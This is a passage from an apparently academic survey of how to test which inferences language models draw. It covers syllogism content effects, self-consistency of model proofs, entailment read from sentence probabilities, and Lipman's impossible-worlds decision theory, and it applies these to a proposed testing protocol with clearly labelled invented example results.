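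*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured the effect with 1,280 syllogisms, arguments with two premises such as "all labradors are dogs". The syllogisms covered all 64 combinations of premises, each with some conclusions that are true in the real world and some that are false. The models had to say whether each argument was valid. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models, in per cent.

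| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | true | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| valid | false | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| invalid | true | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| invalid | false | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect by averaging two gains in accuracy, the gain on valid arguments when the conclusion is true rather than false and the gain on invalid arguments when it is false rather than true. The effect would be 1 if plausibility alone decided the answers and 0 if plausibility made no difference. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, the gains were 39.1 and 30.5 points, so the content effect was 0.348. With written reasoning it fell to 0.096, and for Qwen3-14B it fell from 0.213 to 0.014. Ten models from three families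 showed the same pattern, so most of the bias depends on how the answer is elicited.

A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. A model that calls such an argument invalid is wrong about its validity, but may still draw the consequences of what it accepts, since it never accepted the false premise.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activations just before it answered "valid" and just before it answered "invalid". The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of activations. They found a second direction in the same way for "true" and "false". The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. For two control distinctions, the cosine similarity with the validity direction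 was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the truth direction to the activations could change a model's answer about validity, and models whose two directions were closer showed larger content effects. These results are stronger evidence than the error rates alone, because they show that a model's representation of what is true can affect its judgement of what follows.

### Whether a model stands by its own judgements

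A model can also violate a rule that it states correctly when asked. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested this with proofs that a program can check line by line. In one task, models had to prove 300 theorems of propositional logic about statements with names like A4 and A10. The statements have no content, so plausibility cannot influence the answer. Each step of a proof gives a formula and lists the formulas it is supposed to follow from.

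Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 72 per cent of the theorems, GPT-5.2 proved 53 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 proved 44 per cent. Many of the failed proofs contained elementary mistakes. GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from "if A4 then A10" and A10, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one faulty step from every proof that contained a logical error and asked the model that wrote the proof whether the conclusion followed from the formulas listed. They tested nine leading models on 928 steps in all. The models rejected every step and rated the questions easy, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a five-point scale. They also gave counterexamples, such as making A16 true and A15 false. The rejections alone would not distinguish them from a model that called every isolated step invalid.

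Checking a complete proof was harder for the models than judging one step. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou inserted an error into 53 correct proofs, Gemini 3 Pro located it in 91 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 75 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Checking a proof also requires judging what follows from a few formulas, but the model has to find the right formulas in a long text and make many such judgements in one reply.

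To measure the conflict, Arkoudas and Batzoglou start from what they call epistemic obligations, which resemble commitments but include more than logical consequences. For example, someone who says that Paris is the capital of France must not deny that Paris is in France. A model's answer can require it to give a certain answer elsewhere, or only rule one out. A model that judges that A15 does not follow from "A16 or A15" must not use that step in a proof, but it may write any other proof.

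Their measure compares two sets of a model's answers. Here one set contains its verdicts on single steps and the other contains its 300 proofs. Let r be the share of the proofs that at least one of the verdicts rules out. The simplest measure of stability would be 1 − r. Arkoudas and Batzoglou instead define the Epistemic Stability Index as

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5r) / log 6.

The score is 1 if no proof conflicts with a verdict and 0 if every proof does. In between, it is lower than 1 − r, because the logarithm makes the first few conflicts reduce the score most. The constant 5 can be changed.

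| Model | Conflicting proofs out of 300 | r | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| o3 | 79 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou interpret the index as the probability that a randomly chosen proof agrees with the model's own verdicts. They therefore put the chance of a conflict for GPT-5.2 at nearly 40 per cent. But the index is not a probability, because it is calculated using a logarithm. GPT-5.2 had conflicts in 58 of 300 proofs, or 19 per cent. They also say that for more than half of the models, a proof is more likely than not to conflict with the verdicts. The counts support this only for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

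A model can also raise its index by failing in other ways. The model o3 proved only 22 per cent of the theorems, against 37 per cent for GPT-5, yet its index is nearly twice as high as GPT-5's. Some of its failed proofs were empty because it had given up, and an empty proof cannot conflict with anything. When only incorrect proofs are counted, the index falls to 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 0.38 for GPT-5.2, since most of Gemini's relatively few failures involved a step that it would reject.

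A single bad step makes a proof count as conflicting, so the index can be low even when errors are rare. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that logical errors affect about 0.9 per cent of the lines GPT-5.2 writes and 4 per cent of those GPT-5 writes, and they consider these estimates conservative. Even so, the conflicts show that a model's effective inference closure can include statements that do not follow, as well as omit ones that do. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 does not accept that A15 follows from "A16 or A15", but while writing a proof it added A15 to its conclusions and continued the proof.

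### Reading entailment off the probabilities of sentences

Another method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to pairs of sentences, instead of asking the model questions. The theory is that what people write next depends on what their last sentence already implies. For example, someone who has written "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat".

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this into a theorem. Their simplest version assumes speakers who pick their sentences at random from all those they believe. If n sentences are true in a speaker's world, the probability that she says x and then y is 1/n² if both are true, and 0 otherwise. The probability that she says x twice is 1/n² if x is true. Averaged over all the worlds that speakers may be in, the two probabilities can be equal only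 if there is no world where x is true and y is false. So x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) = p(x, x).

Real speakers do not talk like this, so the main theorem assumes that they try to be informative and brief and never repeat what the listener already knows. Sentences now differ in how much effort they take to say, and the test has to cancel this out. It compares how often y follows x with how often the text ends after x, and does the same for y repeated after itself:

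p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end).

If x entails y, y is as redundant after x as after y itself, so the two sides are equal. An erratum adds that they can also be nearly equal when y almost contradicts x. To test pairs of four-word sentences, estimating the probabilities by counting would take a collection of about 10^10 sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Pairs of ten-word sentences would take ten million times as many. A language model might make the test practical because it can assign probabilities to sentences that aren't in its training data.

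In the follow-up study, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried this with models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. They scored each sentence pair by subtracting the logarithm of the right side of the equation from the logarithm of the left side. In theory, the score should be near zero when x entails y and higher when it does not. On four large collections of sentence pairs, the score separated the two kinds of pair better than chance, but in the opposite direction, with higher scores for pairs with entailment. The reversed test worked better for models that predicted text more accurately, but the original direction worked better for pairs whose entailment depended on "and" and "or".

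They looked for the cause of the reversal in how people write. In samples from books, news, reviews and Wikipedia, between 0.2 and 1.9 per cent of sentences followed from the five before them. Speakers who avoid redundancy should produce about one such sentence in a hundred thousand. Of the redundant sentences, 44 per cent repeated an earlier point and 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. Repetition did not seem to explain the reversal, since the results were also reversed in a version of the test that corrects for it. Explanation may account for it better, because a writer who has set out her reasons can easily state the conclusion, which makes an entailed sentence more likely. But this does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently.

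The method has an advantage for studying inference: it needs no question and so cannot suggest an answer. It comes closest to testing which consequences a model would state unprompted. But if a tester has to learn from labelled examples which direction of the score indicates entailment, the score is not independent evidence of what the model infers. The theory is also about texts that people write, and may fit chat assistants less well because companies train them further on feedback.

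### When the textbook rule is wrong

All of these tests need a standard of correctness, and classical logic is a poor one for some sentences of ordinary English. In classical logic, "if p then q" means "not p or q". On this reading, learning that a fair coin will probably not be tossed would make "if the coin is tossed, it will land heads" more probable, when in fact its probability stays at one half. Holliday and colleagues note that philosophers and linguists almost universally reject this reading of "if", for this and other reasons.

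A tester who marks a model's answers by the rules of classical logic can count good judgement as error. Classical logic always accepts contraposition, the inference from "if p then q" to "if not q then not p". From "if it's Monday, the museum is closed", it does follow that if the museum is open, it is not Monday. But from "if it's raining, it's not raining hard", it does not follow that if it is raining hard, it is not raining. The models that Holliday and colleagues tested mostly rejected contraposition. They also mostly rejected the inference from "if the match is struck, it will light" to "if the match is soaked and then struck, it will light", which classical logic also accepts.

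Even modus ponens has a disputed case, which the philosopher Vann McGee described in 1985. Suppose three basketball teams remain in a tournament, and the Lakers have an 80 per cent chance of winning, the Warriors 15 and the Celtics 5 (the percentages are invented). It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will, and it is 85 per cent likely that the Warriors won't win. Modus ponens yields "if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will", but if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics have only a 5 in 20 chance. When they answered without writing out their reasoning, the models that scored best on the other rules all accepted this inference. They had presumably learned a rule that is safe for simple statements and applied it to a conditional inside a conditional.

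A tester can avoid the problem by using only rules and sentences on which logicians and ordinary speakers agree. She can also look for sets of answers that conflict on any reasonable reading. Holliday and colleagues found such a set using "must" and "might". Here it is with the museum:

1. From "if it is Monday, the museum must be closed" and "it is not the case that the museum must be closed", infer that it is not Monday.
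2. From "the museum might not be closed", infer that it is not the case that it must be closed.
3. From "if it is Monday, the museum must be closed" and "the museum might not be closed", infer that it is not Monday.

Somebody who doesn't know what day it is can accept the premises of 1 and still think that it may be Monday, so there is a good case for rejecting 1. But anyone who accepts both 1 and 2 has to accept 3, since 2 turns the premises of 3 into those of 1. Many models accepted 1 and 2 but rejected 3. These answers conflict whatever "must" means, as long as it means the same thing each time. Leading models also contradicted themselves much of the time on a similar set of questions about "or", even when all three were asked in one session. How often they did so depended on the order of the questions.

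### A different meaning or a mistake

The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more general difficulty in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970). He argued that someone who appears to deny a basic law of logic has changed the subject, because their use of "not" or "or" gives the word its meaning. If a speaker infers A15 from "A16 or A15", we might conclude either that she reasons badly or that she means "and" by "or".

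When a language model seems to break a rule of inference, the better explanation is sometimes that it interprets the words differently. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as an error the argument that if you want to drive a car, you are obliged to have a licence, that you do not want to drive, and that you are therefore not obliged to have one. This is a formal fallacy, but in conversation "if" often suggests "only if", and on that reading the conclusion follows. A tester can check which reading a model uses by asking related questions. A model that takes "if" to mean "if and only if" should also infer that anyone who is obliged to have a licence wants to drive, and should say that the rule is false if people who don't want to drive are obliged to have one too.

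Syllogisms involve a similar ambiguity. Bertolazzi and colleagues give this argument as a valid example: all canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. It is valid in Aristotle's logic but not in modern predicate logic, because if there are no canines, both premises are true even if no dogs are cats. A model that rejects the argument could be using the modern meaning of "all". This cannot explain the content effect, in which models favour arguments with plausible conclusions, because the same forms appear with true and false conclusions and a different meaning of "all" would affect both equally. Ambiguity in the word "valid" is harder to rule out as an explanation. In everyday English a valid point is a reasonable one, and a model that took the word that way would favour plausible conclusions. Holliday and colleagues found that asking whether an argument was "logically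 valid", instead of whether we can "infer" its conclusion, made some models accept fewer fallacies, but some also accepted fewer good arguments.

Notation also affects a model's score. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Flan-T5-large on one set of problems in several notations. It scored 0.69 out of 1 when the problems were in English and 0.28 when they were in the standard symbols of predicate logic. The inferences were the same, so the lower score at least partly reflects trouble reading the symbols.

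The third possibility is a slip, like that of a person who knows the rules of arithmetic but adds a column wrongly. The faulty proofs are the clearest example. To explain them by a difference in meaning, we would have to say that GPT-5.2 used "or" to mean "and" while writing the proof, then returned to the usual meaning when Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked about the step. Such an interpretation could fit any answers, so it predicts nothing. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro may simply have confused two neighbouring premises when it affirmed the consequent, although this would not explain all of its errors.

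Content effects are less clearly slips, because they recur in the same direction. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a system description, Kim and colleagues (2025) traced the parts of language models that handle syllogisms and found mechanisms that work independently of content but are entangled with knowledge of the world. If so, a model can have learned the rule and still apply it unreliably when its knowledge of the world supports or contradicts the conclusion.

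## Recovering an agent's logic from its choices

Asking a language model whether a conclusion follows tests how it judges arguments, but its decisions may depend on different inferences. In the 1990s the economist Barton Lipman developed a way to study the inferences behind an agent's decisions using only its choices. The tester tells the agent some statements, offers it options whose value depends on them, and records its preferences, then repeats this with other statements. The method uses these preferences to construct a set of worlds, some of them logically impossible, over which the agent maximises expected utility.

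### A box and the square root of 2

Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) begins with a choice between $100 and a box containing f(1) dollars. A blackboard defines f(x) as 0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is x, and 200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1, so the box holds $200. This follows from the definition, so in standard decision theory anyone who has read the blackboard knows it and takes the box, but real people don't know the digit.

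Someone who takes the $100 shows that he has not ruled out a world where the digit is 1, although no such world is possible. Taking the box reveals less, because a person who considers all ten digits equally likely expects 0.9 × $200 = $180 from it and may take it too. If the cash offer rises to $190, that person takes the cash if she cares only about the average payoff, while someone who knows the digit still takes the box. Choices therefore reveal an inference only if the payoffs are set so that making the inference changes the choice.

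Lipman gives three objections to including this person in standard theory by adding impossible worlds at the start. First, an option in that theory assigns an outcome to every world. An agent who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 would need at least 100,000 worlds and would have to rank every way of assigning money to them, which is a strange thing to require of a limited reasoner. Second, it is unclear which impossible worlds to add. Third, the standard theory, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, relies on preferences after learning any event, and some of these events would now be nonsense. Nobody has sensible preferences after learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a.

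Savage suspected in 1967, but could not prove, that a theory without logical omniscience would lead to paradox. Lipman avoids the three problems by starting only with preferences over ordinary options after the agent receives consistent information, then deriving the impossible worlds from those preferences. He treats the impossible worlds as part of a description of the preferences, like probabilities and utilities.

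### Which descriptions the agent treats alike

An information set I is a consistent set of statements that the agent is told before choosing. S(I) is the set of possible worlds where every statement in I is true. Two information sets I and J are logically equivalent if S(I) = S(J). An agent who maximises expected utility over possible worlds must have the same preferences after both, because both leave the same worlds possible. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (Bonanno, 2019) connects choice theory with belief revision and keeps this assumption, while Lipman drops it.

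He calls I and J recognised equivalent, written I ≡ J, if they are logically equivalent and the agent has the same preferences over all options after each. If the preferences differ, there is a framing effect. From ≡ he defines an ordering of information sets. I is at least as informative as J for this agent if

I ≡ I ∪ J, or I ≡ J,

where I ∪ J contains the statements of both. The first clause means that adding J to I changes nothing. The second clause turns out to be redundant for every agent the theory can represent.

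Let I contain the two museum premises, p and "if p then q". The agent has drawn the conclusion q if adding q to I changes none of the preferences she has after whatever reasoning she does. She need not be able to explain this or know in advance how she would respond.

Under the definition, I ≡ I ∪ J holds only if J actually follows from I, so the ordering can reveal valid inferences that an agent misses but not invalid ones that she makes. If GPT-5.2 infers A15 from "A16 or A15" and acts on it, the mistake does not appear in its recognised equivalences.

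### Adding the union of two worlds

To reproduce these equivalences, Lipman keeps all the possible worlds and adds others, each of which is a list of statements. S*(I) consists of the worlds in this enlarged set whose lists include I. The enlarged set preserves the agent's equivalences if S*(I) = S*(J) exactly when I ≡ J. Lipman proves that this condition is equivalent to a second one, that S*(I) lies inside S*(J) exactly when I is at least as informative as J. More informative statements then leave fewer worlds open, as in the standard theory.

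An example with p and q shows how adding a world can block an inference. There are four possible worlds, w₁ to w₄. We add an impossible world u, which contains every statement true at w₂ or w₄.

| World | p | if p then q | p and (if p then q) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁: Monday, closed | true | true | true | true |
| w₂: Monday, open | true | false | false | false |
| w₃: another day, closed | false | true | false | true |
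| w₄: another day, open | false | true | false | false |
| u: union of w₂ and w₄ | true | true | false | false |

World u's list includes p because p is true at w₂, and it includes the museum rule because the rule is true at w₄. Their conjunction is true at neither world, so it is not on the list, and neither is q. World u is a superposition of the kind Rescher and Brandom use.

Suppose the tourist sends the agent a single message, "Today is Monday, and if it is Monday the museum is closed." This leaves only w₁ open, so the agent concludes that the museum is closed. If he sends the premises in two messages, w₁ and u are both open, and q is true only at w₁, so the agent does not draw that conclusion.

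This affects her choices if, for example, w₁ has a probability of 0.1, w₂, w₃ and w₄ have 0.2 each, and u has 0.3. A visit is again worth 10 if the museum is open and −5 if it is closed, and a walk in the park is worth 4. After the single message, the visit is worth −5, so she goes to the park. After the two messages, w₁ has a probability of 0.25 and u has 0.75. The museum is open at u, so the visit has an expected value of 0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × 10 = 6.25, and she goes to the museum. Both choices maximise her expected utility.

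We started from the worlds, but Lipman needs to start from the preferences. For each information set I, he pools the statements in all the information sets that the agent recognises as equivalent to I, and the resulting list is one of the worlds. When this agent is given the two premises separately, its pool includes p and the museum rule, but neither q nor "not q", so it is a partial world that does not settle whether the museum is open. If the agent treats an information set as a complete description, the pool for that set is an ordinary possible world.

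### What the theorems require

Lipman assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds and that the agent has finitely many different rankings of the options. He then proves that some enlarged set of worlds preserves her equivalences if and only if the information ordering meets two conditions:

1. It is transitive. If I is at least as informative as J, and J is at least as informative as K, then I is at least as informative as K.
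2. I is at least as informative as J exactly when it is at least as informative as each statement in J taken alone.

He calls preferences consistent if they meet both conditions. To maximise expected utility on the enlarged set as well, the agent must have consistent preferences, and a utility function must be able to express her ranking after each information set, except those that leave her indifferent between all options. These requirements are sufficient if either the language contains at least one contradiction, or an agent whose information completely describes a possible world ranks options by what they yield in that world, using the same utility function for every such world. That function must also have no gaps and no highest or lowest value.

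Lipman's first version of the result, from 1994, represents almost any preferences because it does not require the worlds to preserve exactly the equivalences the agent recognises. Without that requirement, we could give every information set its own world, listing only the statements in that set, and choose the payoffs there to produce whatever ranking we observed. Those worlds would reproduce the agent's choices, but we could not infer her logic from them, because they would distinguish between all information sets, including pairs she treats alike. The 1999 version also requires the possible worlds consistent with her information to have positive total probability. Otherwise, all the probability could go to impossible worlds, and again almost any preferences would fit.

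These restrictions exclude some limited reasoners, such as the step-bounded agent, who can get from I to J and from J to K but not from I to K. Lipman concludes that this agent's information ordering would not be transitive.

Turning this into a test takes some care. Suppose she can apply modus ponens only once, and give her p, the museum rule and a bus rule, "if the museum is closed, bus 9 does not run". She infers that the museum is closed but not that the bus is cancelled. If we add q to her information, she can now infer the cancellation, and her choice of transport changes. By the definition, then, the three statements are not at least as informative as q, even though she has inferred q from them. The violation appears if we start with a smaller set:

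- Let J contain p and the museum rule. Adding q to J changes nothing, so J is at least as informative as q.
- Let I contain the bus rule as well. I includes J, so it is at least as informative as J.
- Adding q to I does change her choice of transport, so I is not at least as informative as q.

The second condition excludes a different kind of agent. Suppose she hears "p and (if p then q)" as one statement and misses q. Repeating only p or only "if p then q" does not help her, but hearing both again as separate statements makes her notice q. Lipman finds this behaviour quite plausible, but no enlarged set of worlds preserves her equivalences. This is because a world's list includes two statements together exactly when it includes each of them, so the combination can't exclude a world that neither statement excludes.

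Lipman also asked in 1994 which preferences fit Levesque's logic of explicit belief, and few do. An agent whose preferences fit must make the same choices after two separate premises as after their conjunction. This requirement alone excludes the agent with world u.

### Many sets of worlds fit the same choices

The equivalences come directly from the agent's preferences, but the worlds that explain them are not unique. We can replace u with two partial worlds, one listing the statements true at both u and w₁, and the other listing those true at both u and w₃. The new set of worlds gives the same equivalences. World u is contradictory, since it lists both "today is Monday" and "today is not Monday". The two replacements leave some questions open but contain no contradictions, because each is part of a possible world.

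The worlds that Lipman builds by pooling are all partial in this way, so the theorem does not show that an agent who misses an inference entertains a contradiction.

Adding a world that lists only what two worlds in the set have in common does not change the agent's equivalences, because an information set is part of the new list exactly when it is part of both original lists. Even a perfect reasoner's preferences therefore fit a set that includes a world where it is Monday and the museum is neither open nor closed. Lipman uses such worlds to represent perfect reasoners who violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two options must not depend on outcomes they share. So impossible worlds in a representation do not by themselves show that the agent reasons badly.

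The agent's choices don't determine the probabilities either, because Lipman places no restriction on the options' values at impossible worlds. We gave u a probability of 0.3 and the visit a value of 10 there. If we lower u's probability to 0.1 and raise the visit's value there to 17.5, the visit after the two messages is again worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 17.5 = 6.25. No real visit is worth 17.5, but the theorem doesn't exclude that value.

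Assumptions about the agent can reduce this freedom. Lipman shows that if she draws every classical consequence of any single statement, and the language contains no contradictions, then her worlds must be unions of intersections of possible worlds, where an intersection lists what some possible worlds have in common. This excludes many arbitrary lists, but world u and its two replacements all fit the description, so both explanations remain possible.

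### Impossible states in other rules for choosing

Cozic (2005) argues in *Impossible states at work* that impossible worlds suit decision theory better than the other ways of avoiding logical omniscience he considers. A rule such as maximin, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, bases the choice on the worlds an agent leaves open. An awareness filter does not change those worlds, so it can affect choices only if the theorist rewrites the rule to respond to lists of sentences. The existing rule can be applied to impossible worlds along with possible ones.

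In one of Lipman's examples, an agent buys x units of insurance at a price of π per unit, which leaves her with w − πx if there is no disaster and y + x if there is one. With invented values of 100 for w, 20 for y and 0.25 for π, 64 units leave her with 84 in either case. If she follows maximin, she buys them, because without insurance she could end up with 20. Now suppose she knows the formula but hasn't worked out 100 − 0.25 × 64, and leaves open an impossible world where the answer is 10. She then declines the policy, because its worst outcome is 10 and she would have at least 20 without it. Lipman expects limited reasoners to prefer simple contracts in some cases, because a contract that removes all risk may still look risky to someone who cannot work out its terms.

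Cozic also uses impossible worlds to model learning about logic. In his example, four possible worlds have a probability of 1/8 each, and an impossible world, where "it's sunny" is true but "it's sunny or windy" is false, has a probability of 1/2. The agent therefore gives "sunny" a probability of 3/4 and "sunny or windy" only 3/8. When she learns that the first implies the second, she updates as she would on news about the weather. She rules out the impossible world and rescales the other probabilities, which gives "sunny" 1/2 and "sunny or windy" 3/4.

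He acknowledges that the framework contains no theory of how real agents reason. The framework also assumes that the agent always applies the choice rule correctly, whatever worlds she leaves open. A language model could infer that the museum is closed and still make a mistake when comparing the remaining options.

### Bets that can reveal fallacies

*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) recovers an agent's worlds from her bets on statements. A bet pays a fixed amount if at least one statement on a list is true. The agent perceives that A implies B if adding A to a list that already includes B never makes the bet more valuable to her. Suppose she accepts that the museum is closed on Mondays, and she holds a bet on "the museum is closed". Adding "today is Monday" should be worth nothing to her, since the bet already pays if the museum is closed. If she would pay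 for the addition, she has not seen the implication.

This definition does not require the implication to be logically valid, so it can reveal fallacies as well as missed inferences. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 per cent of subjects ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". Some may have taken the shorter statement to mean that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist. Others may have taken "and" to mean "or". Piermont and Zuazo-Garin suggest offering a bet on the longer statement and then adding the shorter one to the list. The added bet is valuable to subjects who think the shorter statement rules out feminism, but worthless to those who read "and" as "or". A similar pair of bets could help a tester decide whether a language model has made a mistake or understands a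 word differently.

If the agent's preferences over bets are transitive, some set of worlds reproduces exactly the implications she perceives. The largest such set contains every world compatible with her choices. If she distinguishes only finitely many groups of bets, there is also a smallest set, which contains only the worlds needed to explain her choices. Each is unique apart from renaming or duplicating worlds, and every set in between fits too. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) proves a related result, that an agent's perceived implications determine which contingencies she has in mind if she meets a condition called coherency.

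Agents who run out of steps remain a problem. Let r be "bus 9 is not running", and suppose an agent accepts the museum and bus rules but can apply only one of them. She values a bet on r the same as a bet on "q or r", since q implies r in one step. By similar reasoning, she values a bet on "q or r" the same as one on "p, q or r", and a bet on "p, q or r" the same as one on "p or r". But she would pay more for a bet on "p or r" than for one on r, because she does not see that p implies r. Her indifference is not transitive, so the theorem does not apply.

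### A protocol for a language model

Lipman doubted that anyone could observe enough of an agent's preferences for a conclusive test. A person who has learned that the museum is closed cannot return to not knowing it. A tester can give a language model each information set in a fresh session, so this obstacle disappears. What remains is the number of sessions. Ten statements have 1,024 subsets, and with two choices for each subset and 100 repetitions a full test would take more than 200,000 sessions. In practice, a tester has to choose the sets that bear on a particular inference:

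1. Write logically equivalent information sets, such as the premises in one message, the premises in two messages, and the premises with the conclusion added. Check the equivalence by hand or with a program.
2. Offer the same options, in the same words, after each set. Check that the model chooses differently when it is told the conclusion and when it is told nothing. If it always picks the park, every set will look equivalent.
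3. Repeat each session many times, swap the order and labels of the options in half of them, and count refusals separately.
4. Include reworded and reordered versions of the same information set. Lipman's sets have no order, but a prompt does, and these versions show how much the choices vary when only the wording or order changes.
5. Compare the choices after different sets, then test whether the information ordering is transitive.

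*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a check for step 3. If a model is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards either label, each label should have half the probability. In the study, these probabilities come directly from the model's output, which can replace repeated sampling if the model answers immediately. If the model writes a chain of thought first, the tester has to sample, because the probabilities depend on what the model wrote.

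The following results are invented. Model D chooses between the museum and the park, in 100 sessions for each row.

| Statements given to Model D | Chose the museum |
|---|---|
| none | 81 |
| "p and (if p then q)", in one message | 8 |
| p and "if p then q", in two messages | 37 |
| the same two messages, reworded | 34 |
| p, "if p then q" and q, in three messages | 6 |

Joining the two messages into one changes the count by 29, compared with 3 for rewording them. If the true shares for one message and two were equal, a gap of 29 or more would occur by chance in about one in a million tests, so Model D does not treat one message and two as equivalent. With one message, it chooses almost as it does when told the conclusion, so its behaviour matches that of the agent with world u. A tester who recorded only the majority choice would have missed this, because the park is the majority choice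 in all four rows with statements.

Showing that two sets are equivalent is harder than showing that they are not. The counts of 8 and 6 are compatible with a true difference of up to about 9 percentage points, so the tester must decide in advance the largest difference she will ignore. For shares near one half, estimating a difference to within 5 points takes about 770 sessions for each set. She should also test other options and other stakes, since Lipman's definition requires the same preferences over all options.

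Model E answers a second question, whether to take bus 9 or a slower tram. The bus rule is harder than the cloakroom rule to guess from general knowledge.

| Statements given to Model E | Chose the museum | Chose bus 9 |
|---|---|---|
| p, museum rule | 7 | 72 |
| p, museum rule, q | 5 | 70 |
| p, museum rule, bus rule | 8 | 66 |
| p, museum rule, bus rule, q | 6 | 12 |

Adding q to either of the first two statements changes the number of sessions in which Model E takes the bus by at most 2. When the bus rule is also included, adding q reduces that number from 66 to 12, whereas it would change nothing if the ordering were transitive. If these differences hold up in larger samples, no enlarged set of worlds preserves Model E's equivalences, and a model of step-bounded reasoning describes it better. The tester can check this by letting Model E reason in writing before it chooses, to see whether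 it then avoids the bus without being told q.

### The nearest published experiments

As of October 2026, no published work appears to apply Lipman's method to a language model. The closest use of representation theorems is in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which draws on three of them to test whether a model's probabilities are coherent, whether its preferences are rational, and whether it maximises subjective expected utility. A program can measure violations from the model's answers to artificial choice problems, without human labels, and training can then penalise them. These tests measure how far a model departs from the standard theory, but they do not recover a weaker logic that would explain the violations. Andrews also warns that a model can satisfy all the axioms and still have arbitrary beliefs and goals.

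Two other studies use similar terms for different things. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests whether models' preferences between lotteries are transitive. Model E could pass that test after every information set, even though its information ordering is not transitive. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's stated probabilities and its choices to estimate how bad it considers different errors. This recovers the model's preferences, whereas Lipman's method is meant to recover what the agent infers.

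Experiments on framing come closer to the first half of the protocol. Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices in four scenarios involving risk. Each scenario had an original wording, two paraphrases and a mirrored version that described gains as losses or losses as gains. When no further information was available, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. The gap was smaller in all six models when they could first open two cards with more information. An agent can therefore come closer to recognising two descriptions as equivalent when it knows more, so a tester has to keep the rest of the context fixed.

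The descriptions also have to be logically equivalent, which is easy to get wrong. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two versions of a vote between options A and B, with 20 fresh sessions for each version. In the first version, people who choose A survive, and people who choose B die if less than half choose B. In the second, people who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of responses to the first version and 68.8 per cent to the second.

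Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but the first never states that people who choose B survive if at least half choose B. Most readers would assume this, but the omission gives a cautious reader a reason to avoid B, which the second version removes. The second version leaves open what happens if exactly half choose each option. In Lipman's terms, the two information sets leave different possible worlds open. The result therefore shows that wording strongly affects the models' choices, but not that the models failed to recognise an equivalence.

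Stronger models may recognise more equivalences. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), weaker models needed different levels of confidence before acting, depending on which of several supposedly equivalent descriptions they received. The strongest models showed little of this effect. The form of the description matters too. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found framing effects in GPT-4o and o3 when it presented decisions as stories, but not as mathematics. In the mathematical version, both models were always indifferent between the options, whether the problem involved gains or losses.

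The models may have recognised the equivalence in symbols but missed it in words, or they may have recognised it both times but still responded to the words "gain" and "loss". Lipman sets aside framing effects of the second kind, where the agent knows that two descriptions are equivalent and still chooses differently. Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so a tester also has to ask the model whether the two descriptions are equivalent.

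## Finding incoherence by betting against stated probabilities

A model's choices can show that it treats two information sets differently, but under Lipman's theorems they do not determine its probabilities. A tester can instead ask the model for its probabilities and check whether they are consistent. Suppose a model gives these answers in three separate sessions. The "if" in the second statement has its classical sense, so the statement is false only on a Monday when the museum is open.

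| Statement | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| p: today is Monday | 0.90 |
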